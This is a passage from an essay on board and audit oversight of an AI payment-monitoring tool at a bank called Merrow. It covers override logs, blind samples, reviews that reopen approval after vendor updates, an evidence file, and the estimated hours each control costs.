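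*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI that writes and tests software, proposes comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate, and argues that someone who never overrides a machine known to make errors "is not reviewing". This is right over many cases but too harsh over a few cases. If the tool is wrong 2% of the time, an analyst who checks 50 recommendations has a 36% chance of seeing no errors (0.98^50).

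A high override rate also has several possible explanations. Reviewers may be careful, careless or hostile to the tool, or the tool may be bad. The EDPS says that an organisation should not put a system into use if it needs frequent human intervention to work properly. Setting a target for overrides would make the figure even less useful, because analysts could meet it by reopening a few harmless payments at the end of each month. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, targets discouraged intervention by rewarding the number of debt notices issued, and many employees processed the notices without proper review.

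Merrow therefore records more than the override rate. For each override, the analyst notes the reason, any evidence from outside the tool, the time spent, and whether the bank carried out the change. Each quarter, internal audit also has someone review the cases behind 100 accepted recommendations without seeing what the tool recommended. When the bank later learns whether a payment was criminal, it records this in the log. After a year, the committee can see how many overrides were right and estimate how many of the tool's errors the analysts accepted.

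### When approval should reopen

All these tests can go well while the tool's job changes. Eva Erpenbach's *Board Oversight of AI* (2026), an article on Oxford University's law blog, proposes catching this with a functional continuity review, a periodic check that a system still shapes the same decision, with the same risk and under the same duty, as when the company approved it. Reviewers check whether staff followed the approved steps, as in an ordinary process check, and also whether those steps still apply to what the tool now does.

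She describes how a tool meant to support a decision can end up determining it because people defer to the tool. A tool bought to summarise documents may start ranking them, which carries different legal risks. A vendor can also change how a system behaves through a routine update while the company's records still refer to the original approval.

Merrow's tool gained tasks after approval in much this way. None looked important enough to bring back to the board, but together they made the tool a source of evidence about itself.

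The committee decides that any of these events should reopen approval:

- the vendor updates the underlying model, or the bank changes vendor;
- the tool gets a new source of data or starts keeping data for longer;
- staff connect it to another system;
- someone wants to use it for a new task or a new group of customers;
- the bank changes the alert threshold;
- the bank removes a human check or cuts the time for it;
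- people outside the bank find a serious case that the tool missed.

Erpenbach suggests several of the events involving updates, vendors and connections, and the rest come from Merrow's experience. In its checklist, the EDPS also tells organisations to reconsider their oversight whenever they update a system, because a change in its logic can make reviewers' training obsolete.

Testing before approval can't replace this. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that nobody can list in advance every way an AI agent might act or fail, and that thorough testing costs too much for most companies.

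If the vendor updates its model every month, a full review each time would soon become routine paperwork. Merrow instead keeps a secret set of 200 old payments for which investigators know the answers. After each update, internal audit runs the old and new versions of the model on them. If the results differ on more than two payments, or the tool has a new use, audit refers the update to the committee. Otherwise it just records the result. The set can't reveal new behaviour on payments unlike those 200, so audit replaces a quarter of them every year.

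Once a year, regardless of what has happened, the committee asks what the tool does now, who relies on it and whether that is still what the directors approved. Erpenbach presents no evidence that companies which do this have fewer failures. She relies on examples of how a tool's use can come to differ from what was approved, and these are reason enough for a review that takes so little effort.

### The evidence file

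The company secretary keeps one file for each quarter. It contains:

- the current map and the list of reserved decisions;
- the test plan, with its date and pass mark;
- the sampled payments and the reviewers' answers;
- the sealed list of planted errors, opened after the test;
- the override log;
- complaints and regulators' letters as they arrived;
- the directors' provisional views;
- what the committee decided, and proof that someone did it.

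According to the accounting firm EY, COSO, an American body known for its internal control framework, also took this approach in guidance it published in February 2026. EY says the guidance calls for evidence of how AI shapes judgments as they happen, as well as checks on final outputs.

People who don't operate the tool put the file together, and they keep the raw results as well as any summary. A cover note lists every item that AI helped to produce. The EDPS cites a proposal that organisations disclose whether their human oversight relies on AI, and a regulator reading the file would want to know whether Merrow's does.

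The file should contain some poor results. If three years of tests found no missed payments, wrong overrides or late complaints, an auditor should first suspect that the tests were too easy. Merrow's first file contains a reviewer score of 70% and a plan to improve it, which makes the file's better results easier to believe.

### What the controls cost

The hours below are rough estimates for Merrow, including directors' time. They come to about 740 a year, less than half of one full-time job.

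| Control | Owner | What it shows | What it cannot show | How it could become a formality | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map of the tool | Compliance manager, checked by internal audit | Where the tool influences decisions and evidence | Whether it works | Staff copy last year's map | 40 |
| Reserved decisions | Committee chair | Who must decide | Whether that person thought independently | The named person signs whatever the tool recommends | 5 |
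| Independent channels | Company secretary and head of internal audit | Problems the tool did not report | Problems nobody outside has noticed | Someone summarises the complaints first | 60 |
| Views before advice | Each director | Whether the tool changed a director's mind | Whether another AI supplied the view | Directors write "no concerns" every time | 12 |
| Working without the tool | Head of the analysts' team | Whether people could take over | How they would cope in a long outage | The team practises on easy alerts | 170 |
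| Blind sample | Internal audit | An upper limit on missed payments | That there are none | Reviewers see the scores, or hurry | 240 |
| Seeded errors | Internal audit | How many known kinds of error reviewers find | Whether they would find a new kind | Planted errors are obvious or leak out | 100 |
| Override log and re-reading | Internal audit | Whether people overrule the tool for good reasons | Errors that never raised an alert | Managers set a target rate | 70 |
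| Functional continuity review | Committee chair, with internal audit | Whether the tool still has its approved job | Whether it does that job well | Everyone ticks "no change" | 40 |

A small company could drop many of these controls. Langer and colleagues worry that unclear oversight rules will most burden small businesses without compliance departments, and the EDPS accepts lighter checks for lower-risk uses. A firm with 15 employees that uses AI to summarise board papers and spot suspicious invoices could do without seeded errors, formal rehearsals and a separate override log, and could ask for directors' provisional views only on its largest decisions.

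It should keep a one-page map, a complaints address that a director reads, and a rule that any new use of the tool goes back to the board. Its outside accountant could also spend about 10 hours a year checking 60 unflagged invoices without seeing the tool's scores. If all 60 were clean, the miss rate could still be about 5%, which is tolerable for small invoices but not for money laundering. A payments company with 15 employees would therefore need more of Merrow's controls than a much larger company that uses AI only to format its board papers.
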